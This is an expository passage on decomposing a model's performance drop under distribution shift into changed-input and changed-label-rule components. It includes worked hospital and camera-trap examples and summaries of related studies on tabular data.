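When a model does worse in a held-out environment, labelled cases from that environment can show how much of the drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relationship between inputs and labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a method for this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It needs enough labels to evaluate the model, but fewer than training a new one would require.

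Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ in the training environment, and $r_Q(x)$ its expected loss at the same input in the new one. The two are comparable only at inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution $S$ whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

It gives most weight to inputs that are common in both environments. The rise in risk then splits into three parts:

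$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{changed inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed label rule}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{changed inputs}}.$$

Take a model trained at one hospital and tested at another, with only two kinds of patient.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the training hospital | 80% | 20% | |
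| Share at the new hospital | 20% | 80% | |
| Share in the shared distribution | 50% | 50% | |
| Error rate at the training hospital | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Error rate at the new hospital | 10% | 40% | 34% |

On the shared distribution, the error rate is 20% with the training hospital's labels and 25% with the new hospital's. Of the total rise of 20 points, 6 come from moving from the training distribution to the shared one, 5 from the changed label rule, and 9 from moving from the shared distribution to the new one. Changed inputs therefore account for 15 points.

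The changed label rule would account for 2 points if the comparison uses the training hospital's mix of patients and 8 points if it uses the new hospital's. A report of such a split should therefore state which mix it uses.

One can estimate the shared distribution with the same classifier that estimates density ratios. Each case from the training environment gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the new environment, and each new case gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the training environment. These weights never exceed 1, so they are much more stable than density ratios. The cases from the training environment must not include any used to train the model, because overfitting would then look like a shift.

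The label-rule part measures a change in loss, not in $m(x)$. If a model predicts 0.5 and the true probability moves from 0.7 to 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.25 both times, so the split shows no change. If labels at a new site are noisier but have the same average, the label-rule part rises with the loss even though $m(x)$ is unchanged. The tests for a shared conditional expectation are therefore still necessary.

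Cai and colleagues tried the method on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job.

| Problem with the training data | Accuracy in the new population | Main part of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia, with no record of education; tested in Maryland | 61% | Label rule | Add education | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 66% | Inputs | Collect data on all ages | 73% |
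| Too many people aged 25 or under | 69% | Inputs | Reweight the data | 80% |

In each case, the remedy based on the split worked. But Cai and colleagues created these problems themselves, by removing a variable or skewing the ages, so a natural shift with several causes would be a harder test.

They also used the method to investigate why an invariance method failed on satellite images. Domain-adversarial training, which makes the features of different environments hard to tell apart, did no better than ERM on images from later years. It reduced the loss from changed features, but it also made the relation between features and label less stable, which increased the loss from changes in that relation.

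### Higher error with the same conditional expectation

Error can rise in a new environment even when $m(x)$ is unchanged and the model has learned it perfectly. Suppose a camera-trap model is wrong about 1% of daylight pictures and 30% of dusk pictures. The dusk pictures are indistinguishable and seven in ten show a coyote, so the model labels them all "coyote" and is wrong about the other three. If 10% of pictures come from dusk at one site and 50% at another, and the rest come from daylight, the error rate is 3.9% at the first site and 15.5% at the second, and no other predictor could do better with these pictures.

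Cai and colleagues' method would attribute the whole 11.6-point rise to changed inputs. They suggest reweighting the training data when much of the loss comes from hard inputs that are common in both environments, but that would not help here because reweighting can reduce only excess risk. All of this error is noise, so a camera that takes clearer pictures at dusk would help more than any training method.

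For a yes/no label, the model's own probabilities can help distinguish noise from excess risk. If its predictions equal $m(x)$, the expected error rate at a new site is the average of the smaller of $f(x)$ and $1-f(x)$. Computing this average requires no labels, and at the second site it is 15.5%. If a labelled sample shows an error rate of 25%, the other 9.5 points must come from something other than noise, such as poor coverage or a changed label rule. The check is useful only if the model's probabilities are accurate in the training environments.

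With enough labels from the new site, one can instead train a model there and use its error as a rough estimate of the lowest error attainable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether this is the right ceiling on performance for their benchmark, but leave the question open. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell whether an accuracy of 46% on Terra Incognita reflects hard pictures or a poor model.

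### Which kind of shift is more common

In tabular data, such as census or medical records, the label rule seems to change more often than it does in images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in the label's distribution given the inputs were the most common. They warn that findings about which methods work may not carry over from benchmarks that implicitly focus on covariate shift.

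A plausible reason, given in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), is that a picture usually contains what the annotator needs to label it, while a table often lacks important causes of the label. The missing education variable in the employment example had the same effect. The paper evaluates methods on 7,650 pairs of places from three datasets on income, mobility and public health insurance.

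Newer results also support this, but less directly. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested two models on nine tabular datasets. Both XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN v2, a pretrained network for tables, were more accurate under covariate shift than when the label rule changed. XGBoost was the more accurate model in both cases. The accuracies for the two kinds of shift come from different datasets, so some of the difference between them may reflect how hard each task was.

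Five datasets are too few to estimate how often the label rule changes in tabular data, so measuring the split for the specific problem is more informative. If the label-rule part is large, the next step is to find the variables responsible. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) describes a method that searches for a small set of features that explains the difference in a model's performance between two environments. In the paper's experiments, the method identified the shifted features much more accurately than the alternatives and needed few samples from the new environment.
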